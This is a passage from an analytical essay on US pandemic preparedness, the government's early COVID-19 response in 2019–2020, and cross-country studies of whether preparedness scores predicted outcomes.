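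The government had tried to buy more ventilators. In 2010 HHS hired a small Californian company, Newport Medical Instruments, to design a portable model that would cost less than $3,000, and planned to buy up to 40,000. A larger manufacturer, Covidien, bought Newport in 2012 and later asked to leave the contract, reportedly because it was not profitable enough. HHS started again with Philips and ordered 10,000 ventilators in September 2019, but none had arrived when the pandemic began. More money might not have prevented this, because the government depended on one supplier and had no alternative when the company changed hands.

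By 2020 the preparedness grants had shrunk to $675 million for health departments and about $275 million for hospitals. During Crimson Contagion, Illinois and Chicago asked to use these grants for the response. Federal officials verbally agreed to allow this for 30 days but did not confirm it in writing, so the money would not have been redirected to the response.

Two programmes abroad also shrank. One was PREDICT, which USAID began in 2009 to look for animal viruses that might infect people. Its funding ended in September 2019, and Dahl lists it among the warning systems that were unavailable when COVID-19 appeared. USAID said the programme had reached its planned end. Its absence probably made little difference to the first warning, since PREDICT catalogued viruses and trained laboratory staff but did not monitor hospitals in Wuhan. Some virologists had argued in 2018 that such catalogues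 could not predict which virus would cause a pandemic, and that the money would be better spent on watching for human infections.

Reuters reported that the CDC's Beijing office shrank from 47 staff to about 14 between January 2017 and early 2020. An American epidemiologist who had worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. The CDC denied that the cuts had hampered its work. A resident adviser might have heard about the outbreak from colleagues before it became public. But the adviser would have depended on what those colleagues knew, and local officials were slow to report bad news even to Beijing.

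### How far can this evidence go?

The US government's own two rehearsals, in 2017 and 2019, both assumed influenza, as did Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016. In Crimson Contagion, the 2019 exercise, this gave the players advantages that nobody had in 2020: an imperfect vaccine already in storage, antiviral drugs that worked, and maps of confirmed cases in each state. Laboratories in the scenario could identify the virus, so the exercise could not reveal the problems of responding without a working test, which were among the worst of early 2020 after the CDC's coronavirus test failed.

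The exercise itself partly caused some of the faults HHS recorded. The CDC did not use all its normal systems in August 2019, which helps explain why the states complained that they heard too little. ASPR was also reporting on its own exercise, and many of its recommendations would have given its department more money and authority. But HHS had little reason to invent mistakes of its own, such as the unanswered requests and the contradictory advice.

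No exercise tested how the system would work under a president who publicly played down the disease. HHS came close to noticing this omission when it recommended that future exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics".

Closing these gaps might not have prevented the pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claimed in 2021 that following its earlier recommendations would have greatly helped to prevent COVID-19 from becoming one. But those recommendations concerned the organisation of the American government, and the virus was spreading in several countries before most Americans had heard of it. A full stockpile would very likely have protected nurses in New York in the spring of 2020, but it would not have revealed where the virus was that February.

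## How did the security institutions act from December 2019 to March 2020?

American officials first learned of the outbreak from a public notice. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, an email service for news of unusual diseases, carried a translated report of pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan, and CDC staff read it that day. On 31 December an analyst at NCMI, the Pentagon's medical intelligence centre, entered the notice in a tool for tracking public sources and considered whether it justified a pandemic warning. The House Intelligence Committee (2022) found no earlier activity by any US intelligence agency. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, 73 days after the analyst's entry.

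The table separates what officials knew during those weeks from whom they told and what they did. Many of the dates come from *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

| Date | What officials knew | Who heard it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 December | Wuhan had cases of unexplained pneumonia | Staff at the CDC, NCMI and Homeland Security | NCMI logged the notice |
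| 3–14 January | Thailand had reported the first case outside China | The NSC, after HHS Secretary Alex Azar told his staff to notify it | The CDC set up a response team; the NSC began daily meetings |
| 17–23 January | The United States had a confirmed case; China had locked down Wuhan | Trump, from Azar on the 18th and an intelligence briefer on the 23rd | Screening began at three airports |
| 24 January | NCMI saw a roughly even chance of a pandemic | NCMI's official readers | HHS opened its operations centre |
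| 28–29 January | People without symptoms were reportedly spreading the virus | Trump, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The intelligence agencies received their first joint order to collect more; the White House announced a task force |
| 30–31 January | The virus had reached 18 countries | The public | Azar declared a public health emergency; Trump restricted travel from China |
| Early February | Intelligence analysts thought containment unlikely | Probably Trump, through his daily brief | Screening expanded to more airports |
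| Mid-February | Intelligence warnings were becoming more serious | Both intelligence committees of Congress | FEMA drafted triggers for a change of strategy |
| 24–27 February | NCMI saw an "imminent crisis"; the CDC found a case with no known source | The public, from the CDC | The White House asked for money; Vice President Mike Pence took over the task force; the CDC widened its testing rules |
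| 11–13 March | The World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic | The public | Trump restricted travel from Europe and declared a national emergency |

### The disputed warning of November 2019

In April 2020 ABC News reported that NCMI had warned of the outbreak in November 2019, weeks before the ProMED notice. The story, relayed in *U.S. Intel Officials Warned Coronavirus Could be ‘Cataclysmic Event’* (Towle, 2020), relied on two unnamed officials who said they knew what NCMI's report contained. The officials described briefings to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's Joint Staff and the White House.

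NCMI denied it, and the Defense Department later told the Senate investigators that neither the report nor the briefings existed and that it had not used classified intelligence to identify the outbreak. The department told this to Democratic staff in December 2021, under a Democratic president, so neither the department nor the staff had an obvious motive to protect Trump. House Democrats, who criticised Trump for ignoring later warnings, would have had strong reason to publicise an earlier one.

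The timing also makes the story less plausible. Genetic studies put the first human infection between about mid-October and mid-November 2019, so very few people can have been ill when analysts supposedly noticed an epidemic. Robert Redfield, then director of the CDC, told the Senate investigators that officials in Wuhan had probably been dealing with the disease since September, but he gave this as his opinion. A document could still turn up in classified files, but on the present evidence the denial is much more credible than the claim.

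### January: two briefings and an estimate

The NSC's policy coordination committee began meeting daily on 14 January. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, had authorised the meetings to press the intelligence agencies and the CDC for information, and was disturbed by how little they had. Redfield offered to send a team to China. According to Azar, Beijing did not officially acknowledge American offers of help until 29 January, and an international team that included two Americans arrived only in mid-February.

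On 23 January an intelligence briefer discussed the virus with Trump. According to Dahl, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later said Trump was told the "good news" was that the virus did not appear that deadly. The next day NCMI estimated a "roughly even chance" that the virus would cause a global pandemic within four months. In the standard vocabulary of US intelligence, that phrase means 45 to 55 per cent. Officials had waited twenty years for a pandemic warning that specified an event, a period and a probability, and this was a good one. WHO declared a pandemic 47 days later.

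Trump heard a more alarming account from Pottinger at a briefing on 28 January. A witness told the House investigators that Pottinger was "losing it" as he tried to convince the president that the virus would be "a really big thing", according to CNN's *US intel agencies likely missed chances to investigate Covid pandemic's origin*. Scientists in China had told Pottinger by phone that the virus was spreading far beyond Wuhan, and that about half of cases came from people without symptoms. One compared it to the 1918 flu pandemic rather than to SARS in 2003. On 30 January Trump told an audience in Michigan that the virus was "very well under control".

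Pottinger also took the information to senior health officials, who by his account doubted it because no respiratory disease was known to behave that way. Their doubt was reasonable, since in a study of health workers during the SARS outbreak only about 13 per cent of infections had caused no symptoms. But if Pottinger's contacts were right, temperature checks at airports would miss many infected travellers.

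On 29 January, 29 days after NCMI logged the notice, the intelligence agencies issued their first joint order to step up collection. Until then they had relied mostly on public sources, diplomats' reports and their own expertise. The first valuable intelligence from secret sources reached readers only in late January, and NCMI's analysts told the House investigators that the wait had frustrated them.

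Pottinger recommended restricting travel from China, but health, defence and economic officials resisted. Trump sided with him and imposed the restrictions on 31 January. An internal CDC document from the same day said that such measures might not stop the virus from becoming established but would give hospitals and the public time to prepare. Pottinger says the health officials on the task force later agreed that the restrictions had slowed the spread. The United States did not restrict travel from Europe for another six weeks, and Pottinger later learned that travellers from there had started most of the American outbreaks.

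### February: who changed their mind, and when

In early February one intelligence agency worked on an article for the President's Daily Brief which concluded that containment was unlikely. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than severe influenza. He may have learned this from China's president, whom he had spoken to the day before. He therefore knew by then that the reassuring briefing of 23 January was out of date. He later said he had wanted to keep the country optimistic.

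Some doctors inside the government reached the same conclusion without secret sources. Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, belonged to an email group of current and former officials called "Red Dawn". He compared published figures from China and saw that hospital cases in Hubei province were rising about tenfold each week. On 3 February he wrote that people without symptoms were spreading the disease, so isolating the sick would not be enough. He argued for closing schools and limiting gatherings before the situation looked bad, because these measures would do little once the disease had spread widely.

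Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, received that email. On 10 February he called Mecher's figures "really helpful and scary too" and wanted to show them to Redfield. But on 23 February, when someone sent the group new evidence that people could spread the virus before falling ill, Kadlec replied, "Is this true?!" Nearly two years later, he told Senate staff in an interview that a blind man could have seen the spread. The emails are better evidence than the interview, and they suggest that a capable official who was sympathetic to the warning could read it and still not take it in for three weeks.

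From late January, HHS and the State Department were bringing Americans home from Wuhan, and then from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan. Kadlec said he almost came to blows with a CDC official over who was in charge of the ship's passengers. Anne Schuchat, then second-in-command at the CDC, said cruise ships took up a great deal of time that officials needed to work on masks and on measures to slow the spread at home.

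Intelligence officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a classified briefing on the virus in mid-February, and the Senate's committee also heard one that month. So members of Congress learned of the danger at least a week before the White House asked them for money. On 20 February, Kadlec led the task force through a tabletop exercise on the outbreak. Azar said the group concluded that the virus would probably spread in more than one American community, and that the group would recommend measures to slow the spread.

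NCMI raised its pandemic warning from "probable crisis" to "imminent crisis" on 25 February. Two days later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Coronavirus Intelligence Coordination Group* (2020), a partly declassified internal update, judged a pandemic within 30 days "very likely", which in intelligence usage means at least 80 per cent. The pandemic came 13 days after that update. Also on 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told the public to expect severe disruption to everyday life. The White House responded by requiring its approval for CDC briefings, and it barred the CDC from holding any between 10 March and 11 June.

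Some government offices disagreed with NCMI about the threat. Homeland Security rated the immediate risk to the United States as low until 28 February. The armed forces' health surveillance branch, which like NCMI is part of the Defense Department, did not raise its threat level until mid-March. Officials who wanted to wait could have cited these assessments. On 16 March, three days after the emergency declaration, Trump announced the first nationwide measures to slow the spread.

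### What the congressional reviews found

Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, ordered its study in April 2020, and the committee published it in December 2022. Republican members and staff joined some of the interviews and document reviews, but the Democratic majority wrote the report. The executive branch refused to hand over the president's daily briefs, so investigators reconstructed their contents from drafts and from interviews with the agencies that had contributed. The report therefore says only that Trump likely received his first formal briefing on the virus on 23 January, and that the daily brief probably covered the virus on four consecutive days in February. The report is also "riddled with redactions", according to The Hill's *House Intelligence panel says US should’ve spied on Chinese health officials*, and these completely hide two apparent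 warnings of 11 and 13 February.

The first of its two main findings is that the agencies were slow to direct their spies and intercepts at the outbreak. This finding is well supported by a dated order and by complaints from the government's own analysts. The committee blamed a lack of preparation and a culture that gives more weight to foreign armies than to disease. Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, also by Dahl, is harsher and argues that the agencies at first did little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading.

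It is harder to know what faster spying would have uncovered. NBC New York's *US Should've Spied on Chinese Health Officials* gives the committee's view in its title, but Redfield believed his counterpart at China's national disease control agency learned of the outbreak when he did. If so, Wuhan's city health department held the useful secrets in early January, and few American spies would have thought to target it.

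The second finding is that warnings to the White House were clear and increasingly urgent from late January. Trump had claimed that intelligence officials described the virus in a "very non-threatening" way. His claim fits the official account of the 23 January briefing but not the record of the following weeks. The finding was politically convenient for the committee's Democrats, who had spent years investigating Trump, and nobody outside the executive branch can check it against the briefs. The declassified February update supports the finding for NCMI and its parent agency, but the finding doesn't extend to the whole government, given what Homeland Security was still writing.

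The Senate committee's staff, working for Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, conducted more than 90 interviews and briefings and reviewed over 70,000 pages. They examined the warnings, the health agencies and FEMA. They concluded that the government had spent far too long trying to keep the virus out and had prepared too little for its arrival. They blamed Trump's administration for the decisions of early 2020, but also faulted Congress and earlier presidents for two decades of underfunding.

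Republican reports mostly asked different questions:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Origins of the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (2020), by the Republican staff, concentrated on the Chinese Communist Party's cover-up and the role of WHO.
- Alexander (2020), in *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, wrote as Republican chairman of the Senate's health committee. He noted that HHS had distributed $18 billion to state and hospital preparedness systems over 15 years, and argued that Congress should do even more.
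- The House Intelligence Committee's *Unclassified Summary of the Second Interim Report*, which the Republican minority released a day before the Democrats' study, accused the agencies of playing down a possible link between the virus and a Chinese bioweapons programme. It gave no public evidence, and the agencies had broadly agreed that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

Both parties agree that China withheld information, and American officials would have acted with better information in January if it had not. But one piece of evidence for deliberate concealment has weakened. In May 2020 Homeland Security analysts reported that China had hidden the severity of the disease while it stocked up on medical supplies. In 2022 the department told a Senate committee that the report no longer reflected its position, partly because the analysts had inferred too much from trade figures without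 a second source.

Congress never created an official commission on the pandemic like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September. Four foundations had convened a private group of 34 experts to prepare for such a commission, and the group published its own findings in April 2023. It blamed poor preparedness and coordination, and described a "collective national incompetence in governance", according to Axios' *COVID response exposed "collective national incompetence," commission says* (2023).

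### The test that failed

The CDC designed its own test, which detected particular stretches of the virus's genetic material. At first every sample had to go to the agency's laboratory in Atlanta, and results took several days. In early February the CDC sent test kits to state and local laboratories. During trial runs, many of these laboratories found that part of the kit gave positive results when no virus was present, so they could not use the kits. The fault delayed testing by at least three weeks.

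The CDC has publicly blamed contamination and a design flaw. Some of its scientists still disputed that explanation in interviews with Senate staff, according to CBS News' *Senate report spotlights systemic problems behind early COVID response missteps*. Senate investigators also found inadequate laboratory controls, which is a fair criticism whichever explanation is right.

A bad batch of test kits would have mattered less if another test had been available. But HHS did not seriously involve private companies until late February, and university laboratories had to meet FDA requirements before they could use their own tests. Commercial laboratories had the capacity, since by April they were doing more than 80 per cent of the country's testing.

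The CDC's testing rules made the shortage harder to notice. Until 27 February, the agency generally tested only people who had been to China or in contact with a confirmed case. Someone who caught the virus from an undiagnosed neighbour did not qualify, so the CDC found almost no local spread and told the public that the risk was low. By the end of February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, while tens of thousands had probably been infected. Autopsies later showed that two Californians who had not recently been abroad died of COVID-19 one to three weeks before the first death that officials reported.

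The other ways of finding cases worked no better. The CDC concluded that airport screening had detected few infections for the effort it took. The agency also needed contact details from airlines to trace passengers, but it did not start collecting them for that purpose until 2 March.

### The scramble for masks

On 24 January China banned exports of surgical masks. A State Department memorandum of 7 February reported that one large manufacturer could make only a tenth of its protective suits and gowns because its fabric came from Wuhan. The next day a Homeland Security report noted that 96 per cent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. In mid-February HHS nevertheless assessed that there were "no known immediate problems" with medical supplies. Meanwhile, the State Department used the outbound evacuation flights to carry 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to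 China.

Azar says he told the White House budget office in early February that the government would need a large sum. His department's two emergency funds were almost empty. The budget office did not write to Congress until 24 February, when it said that a lack of resources had not yet held back any agency. Numerous officials later contradicted this.

On 21 March, HHS signed its first large contracts for protective equipment, ordering 598 million N95 respirators. Deliveries began in May, and less than two per cent of the order arrived that month. By then, the small reserve in the Strategic National Stockpile had run out. Its managers had divided it among the states by population. New Jersey, in the middle of a severe outbreak, received less than five per cent of the N95s it requested in March, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 without requesting any.

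### What could a stronger NSC office have changed?

No White House office could have prevented a laboratory error in Atlanta, but NSC staff could have noticed in early February that the whole country was relying on one test. Under the 2016 playbook, they were supposed to ask about this. The head of the FDA, who had the power to approve alternatives, did not join the task force until 1 March. A full-time health directorate would have had good reason to bring him in sooner.

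The agencies clearly needed to coordinate on masks, because the State Department and Homeland Security knew of shortages that HHS was denying. An NSC director could have brought the three together in the second week of February and stopped the shipments to China, but the benefit would have been modest. The first deliveries came about six weeks after the March contracts, so an order on 7 February might have produced its first masks around 20 March. At the rate manufacturers achieved in May, they would have supplied fewer than 12 million masks in the first month, and HHS would still have needed the money to buy them.

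A stronger office might have helped most with the change from containing the virus to slowing its spread. Kyle McGowan, then chief of staff at the CDC, said that under the NSC's committees, career staff debated problems and sent recommendations upwards. After HHS took over the task force at the end of January, he said, the daily meetings were for announcing decisions that others had already made. McGowan's agency had lost influence in the handover, but Schuchat made a similar complaint. A directorate with its own staff could have spent February working out when schools should close and who would tell the governors.

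Whether the subject lacked a senior advocate is less clear. The 2018 merger had removed the full-time senior director for epidemics, but Pottinger outranked any senior director, and he took the warning to the president in person within a month of the first notice. He had been asking the intelligence agencies for more information since 14 January, but the joint order to collect it still took 15 days. A health directorate might have asked in early January, but it could not have supplied informants in Wuhan, whom the agencies would have had to recruit years earlier.

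Such an office could have corrected Kadlec's omission from the first task force list, but could not have prevented a later request to exclude him. Kadlec ran the national stockpile, and according to Azar, the White House left him off the list by mistake. Staff who knew the federal pandemic plan would have caught that in a day. After Pence took over, his chief of staff asked Olivia Troye, a Pence adviser who later became a public critic of Trump, to keep Kadlec out of the meetings. Troye did not give a reason for the request but recalled that Kadlec had been warning loudly that the stockpile would run out.

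## Did countries that looked better prepared fare better?

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, and governments differed in their plans, supplies and experience of epidemics. Comparing these countries is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether preparation helps. In October 2019, just before the outbreak, an international index ranked the United States first and Britain second for epidemic readiness. Britain also has a very thorough official account of what went wrong, because its government set up a public inquiry with legal power to demand evidence.

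### Britain planned for influenza

British officials kept pandemic influenza at the top of the national risk assessment for more than a decade, and VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* quotes the common belief that Britain was "one of the best-prepared countries in the world". Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Her first report, *Module 1 Report* (2024), covers the years before 2020 and concludes that this belief was wrong.

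For each risk, officials planned for a "reasonable worst case." The 2017 public risk register gave 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic. It had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, based on outbreaks like SARS, with up to 100 deaths. Officials therefore planned for a large influenza pandemic and expected any other new disease to stay small. COVID-19 was not influenza, and it killed more than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom.

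Britain's influenza strategy dated from 2011 and was mostly about coping with the sick and the dead. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, Hallett criticised planners for treating a certain level of death as inevitable and giving no thought to suppressing the disease. That assumption was defensible for influenza, because people pass it on within two or three days of catching it and contact tracers can hardly keep up. The COVID-19 virus of early 2020 took about five days, so testing and tracing had a better chance against it, but Britain had no system for doing either on a large scale.

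In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the UK's capability was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 the government had finished acting on eight. Some of the finished work was useful. The emergency pandemic bill that officials drafted after Cygnus became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

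Brexit was one reason for the delay. The government moved staff to prepare for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal in 2019, which it feared would happen. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to this work. The pandemic influenza board did not meet for about a year. Michael Gove, the minister who led the no-deal planning, told the Inquiry that the planning had been good training for a crisis. It probably did help with medicine supplies, but it did nothing to implement the remaining lessons from Cygnus.

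In July 2019 the government also abolished the ministerial committee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, part of Britain's National Security Council, which had already been inactive for some time. Its closure resembles the White House merger of the previous year in that officials kept working on the subject, but ministers lost a regular chance to ask why the work had stalled.

Fully implementing all 22 lessons would mostly have given Britain a better influenza plan. Exercise Alice, a much smaller exercise held in February 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020. Health officials imagined an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. They asked for a study of quarantine and self-isolation for patients' contacts, and for a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. The public did not learn of its findings until 2021.

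The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) said that there would be another pandemic. Hallett's ten recommendations, summarised by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), include a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and a single independent body, created by law, to oversee preparedness. The UK government replied that it would consider them within a wider review of national resilience. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier. The exercise reportedly involved a new enterovirus, so officials had to consider a disease other than influenza.

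Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions made in 2020 and called February a lost month. More reports will follow until 2027, according to the UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Resilience and Preparedness Module 1 Report* (2024).

### Canada had an alert system and did not send an alert

SARS, also a coronavirus, killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and the government founded its Public Health Agency the following year. The agency ran the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, whose analysts had searched the world's news for signs of outbreaks since 1997. They could send alerts to about 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad, according to theBreaker.news.

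The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the network sent no alert about the pneumonia in Wuhan. The network's criteria called for an alert whenever an unusual event might have a serious impact or spread, according to the passage quoted by The Tyee (2021). The Globe and Mail reported in July 2020 that alerts stopped in May 2019, after managers began to require approval from senior officials.

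The missing alert may have made little difference. Radio Canada International's *Public health agency was unprepared for the pandemic says auditor general* (2021) reported that the network did email its Canadian subscribers a daily report with links to news of the outbreak. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that the chief public health officer had read it and alerted the provinces. When asked whether an alert would have changed the spread of the virus, she said any answer was speculative (openparliament.ca).

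Another of Hogan's findings seems more serious. She testified to the House of Commons of Canada (2021) that the agency had judged the danger to Canada with an untested tool that was not designed to estimate what would happen if the virus arrived. Officials knew about the outbreak from the start, but for ten weeks the agency kept telling them the risk was low, even as cases grew. By the time the chief public health officer called the virus a serious risk, in mid-March, Canada had 401 confirmed cases. Governments had also never tested the plan for coordinating Ottawa with the provinces.

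Even so, Canada's death rate over the whole pandemic was less than half the American rate. Canadians had universal health insurance, were less divided over masks and got vaccinated more readily, and any of these could have outweighed a poor start.

### South Korea changed its laws after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman brought MERS home from the Middle East, and doctors at several hospitals failed to recognise it. The government at first refused to say which hospitals were affected. One patient infected about 80 people in and around a crowded emergency department in Seoul. The outbreak, the largest outside the Middle East, infected 186 people and killed 38.

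Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone and credit card records, and required them to publish where patients had been. The government raised the head of its disease control agency to the rank of vice minister, hired more outbreak investigators and opened a 24-hour operations centre. It also created a fast route for approving commercial tests in an emergency. Reuters later reported that the agency's experts held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019 about a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia.

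South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first cases of COVID-19 around 20 January 2020. A week later, when South Korea knew of four cases, its officials met more than 20 medical companies and promised them quick approval for a test. They approved the first test on 4 February. By the end of the month, South Korea had tested more than 80,000 people, while the CDC had tested fewer than 1,200. South Korea recorded about 900 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, but would have had more than 50,000 at the American death rate.

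The testing law is the clearest example in these countries of preparation that worked, because one can trace it from the failure of 2015 to the approval of 4 February. It is harder to say how many lives it saved. South Koreans also remembered MERS and were used to wearing masks, and the closed border with North Korea makes their country almost an island. The phone tracing intruded on privacy in a way that many Americans might have refused to accept. Canada's record after SARS suggests that going through an outbreak does not ensure that a government will use what it has built.

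### How the United States came first

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Beth Cameron, who had designed Obama's White House directorate, helped lead the project. Researchers used published information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They grouped the answers into six categories, each scored from 0 to 100, and a panel of experts decided how much each category should count.

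| Category | Weight | US score | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence of pathogens | 16.3% | 83.1 | 13.5 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 18.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 15.3 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 12.3 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 13.5 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 83.5 |

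The average country scored 40.2. The United States came first because it had many of the things the researchers counted, including laboratories, trained epidemiologists, research programmes and written plans. Its detection score was nearly perfect, but four months later the CDC sent out a faulty test. The researchers worked from documents, so they could credit a country for having a plan but could not find out whether officials agreed on what it meant.

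The index's detailed scores showed where the United States was weak. It ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to health care. It also had the lowest possible score for public confidence in government, which was part of the risk environment, the category with the least weight in the overall score. The index warned that no country was fully prepared. On 26 February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference as a sign that the country was ready.

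### The Lancet study: trust mattered, scores did not

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It looked separately at the share of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died. Preparation might affect these differently, since border closures prevent infections and good hospitals prevent deaths.

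The researchers first adjusted the rates for conditions that governments could not quickly change. For infections, these included income, altitude, population density and season. For deaths, age was by far the most important and explained almost half of the variation. The researchers then tested whether the adjusted rates were associated with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

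Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the World Health Organization's assessment of countries' readiness predicted either outcome, and neither did their individual parts, such as detection and response. The team cited Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores and low adjusted rates. Burundi is a weak example because its death records are incomplete, so its rate is largely an estimate.

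Trust did predict infection rates, which were lower in countries where more people told pollsters that most people can be trusted. Trust in government had a similar but smaller association. The team calculated that, if these relationships were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented 40 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent. Neither kind of trust predicted the share of infected people who died.

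A plausible explanation is that people who trust each other and their government are more willing to follow rules and get vaccinated. Among countries rich enough to have had good access to vaccines, the more trusting ones did have higher vaccination rates. But Bollyky and his colleagues caution that they did not design the study to identify causes. Trust between people is low where inequality and corruption are high, so inequality and corruption may account for part of the 40 per cent. Pollsters also can't be sure that people in authoritarian countries answer a question about the government honestly. About 60 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained, and some of that may be due to luck or to decisions the team did not measure.

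### The reanalysis that found a benefit

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, thought that earlier comparisons had made well-prepared countries look worse because those countries counted their deaths properly and had old populations. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, explain that reported COVID-19 deaths depend heavily on how much a country tests, while excess deaths depend on it much less.

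To correct for age, Ledesma and his colleagues calculated for each of 183 countries:

Comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age in the country)

The sum is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. If that number is 10,000 and the country had 18,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.8, close to the world average of 1.79. Before this correction, countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be chance), but after it they had fewer (−0.39). A score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower after allowing for income, so a country 20 points ahead of another would be expected to have a ratio about 0.84 lower.

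The United States ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on this measure, despite its top score for preparedness. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the best.

The paper overstates its results when it says they confirm that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. It tested 57 relationships and set a strict threshold, p < 0.0009, to guard against chance findings. After the adjustment for income, the overall index had a p-value of 0.0015, which does not meet that threshold. Of the six categories, only the risk environment met it. That category covers matters such as effective government, inequality and infrastructure, most of which few people would call pandemic preparedness.

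A bigger problem is that the result depended on which death estimates were used. The main analysis used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. When the team substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the benefit of a higher index score disappeared. For countries with low scores, the IHME figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and his colleagues suspect that the WHO and Economist estimates rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, since a post-mortem study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

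*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators, 2022) reports that IHME had death records for only 74 of the 191 countries and territories it covered and used a statistical model to estimate deaths in the others. If the model estimates more deaths where health services are poor, and poor health services also lower a country's index score, then some of the relationship between scores and deaths comes from the model. Several of the study's authors also worked for the organisations that make the index, although they declared no competing interests.

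### Why the choice of outcome changes the answer

Early studies compared countries by reported COVID-19 deaths, which depend partly on how well each country detects them. If two countries each lose 200 people per 100,000, but one has good laboratories and records 180 of those deaths while the other records only 20, the country with better laboratories will appear to have fared worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found slightly more reported deaths in countries with higher preparedness scores.

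*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, shows how each correction changes the relationship between index scores and deaths in the first 300 days. Before any correction, each ten per cent increase in the index score was associated with three per cent more reported deaths. Correcting for incomplete records changed this to seven per cent fewer deaths, and correcting for age as well changed it to ten per cent fewer. Only the last figure was close to statistically significant.

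The answer also depends on when researchers stop counting deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the main countries of the European Union plus Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). At the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per head (−0.55). The virus reached the rich travel hubs of western Europe first, and many countries further east had their worst months later.

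*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) included only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, to avoid relying on estimated deaths. Across all 59, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But rich countries had both higher scores and lower excess mortality, and when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was mostly no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the benefit credited to preparedness comes from wealth and stable institutions, although splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect of preparedness harder to detect.

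| Study | Outcome | Countries with higher index scores had |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported deaths, first half of 2020 | Slightly more deaths |
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths in Europe, early 2020 | More deaths |
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths in Europe by July 2021 | Fewer deaths |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Adjusted infections, and deaths per infection | No clear difference |
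| Ledesma and colleagues | Age-adjusted excess deaths, IHME figures | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues | The same, with figures from the World Health Organization or The Economist | No clear difference |
| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, all 59 countries | Fewer deaths |
| Jang and colleagues | The same, within each economic group | Mostly no clear difference |

The Public Health Communication Centre, a research group in New Zealand, reports that higher index scores strongly predicted fewer age-adjusted excess deaths in countries with land borders but not in island states. New Zealand ranked only 35th in 2019, but it closed its borders and eliminated the virus for long periods, a strategy the index hardly covered.

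### How many lives would earlier action have saved?

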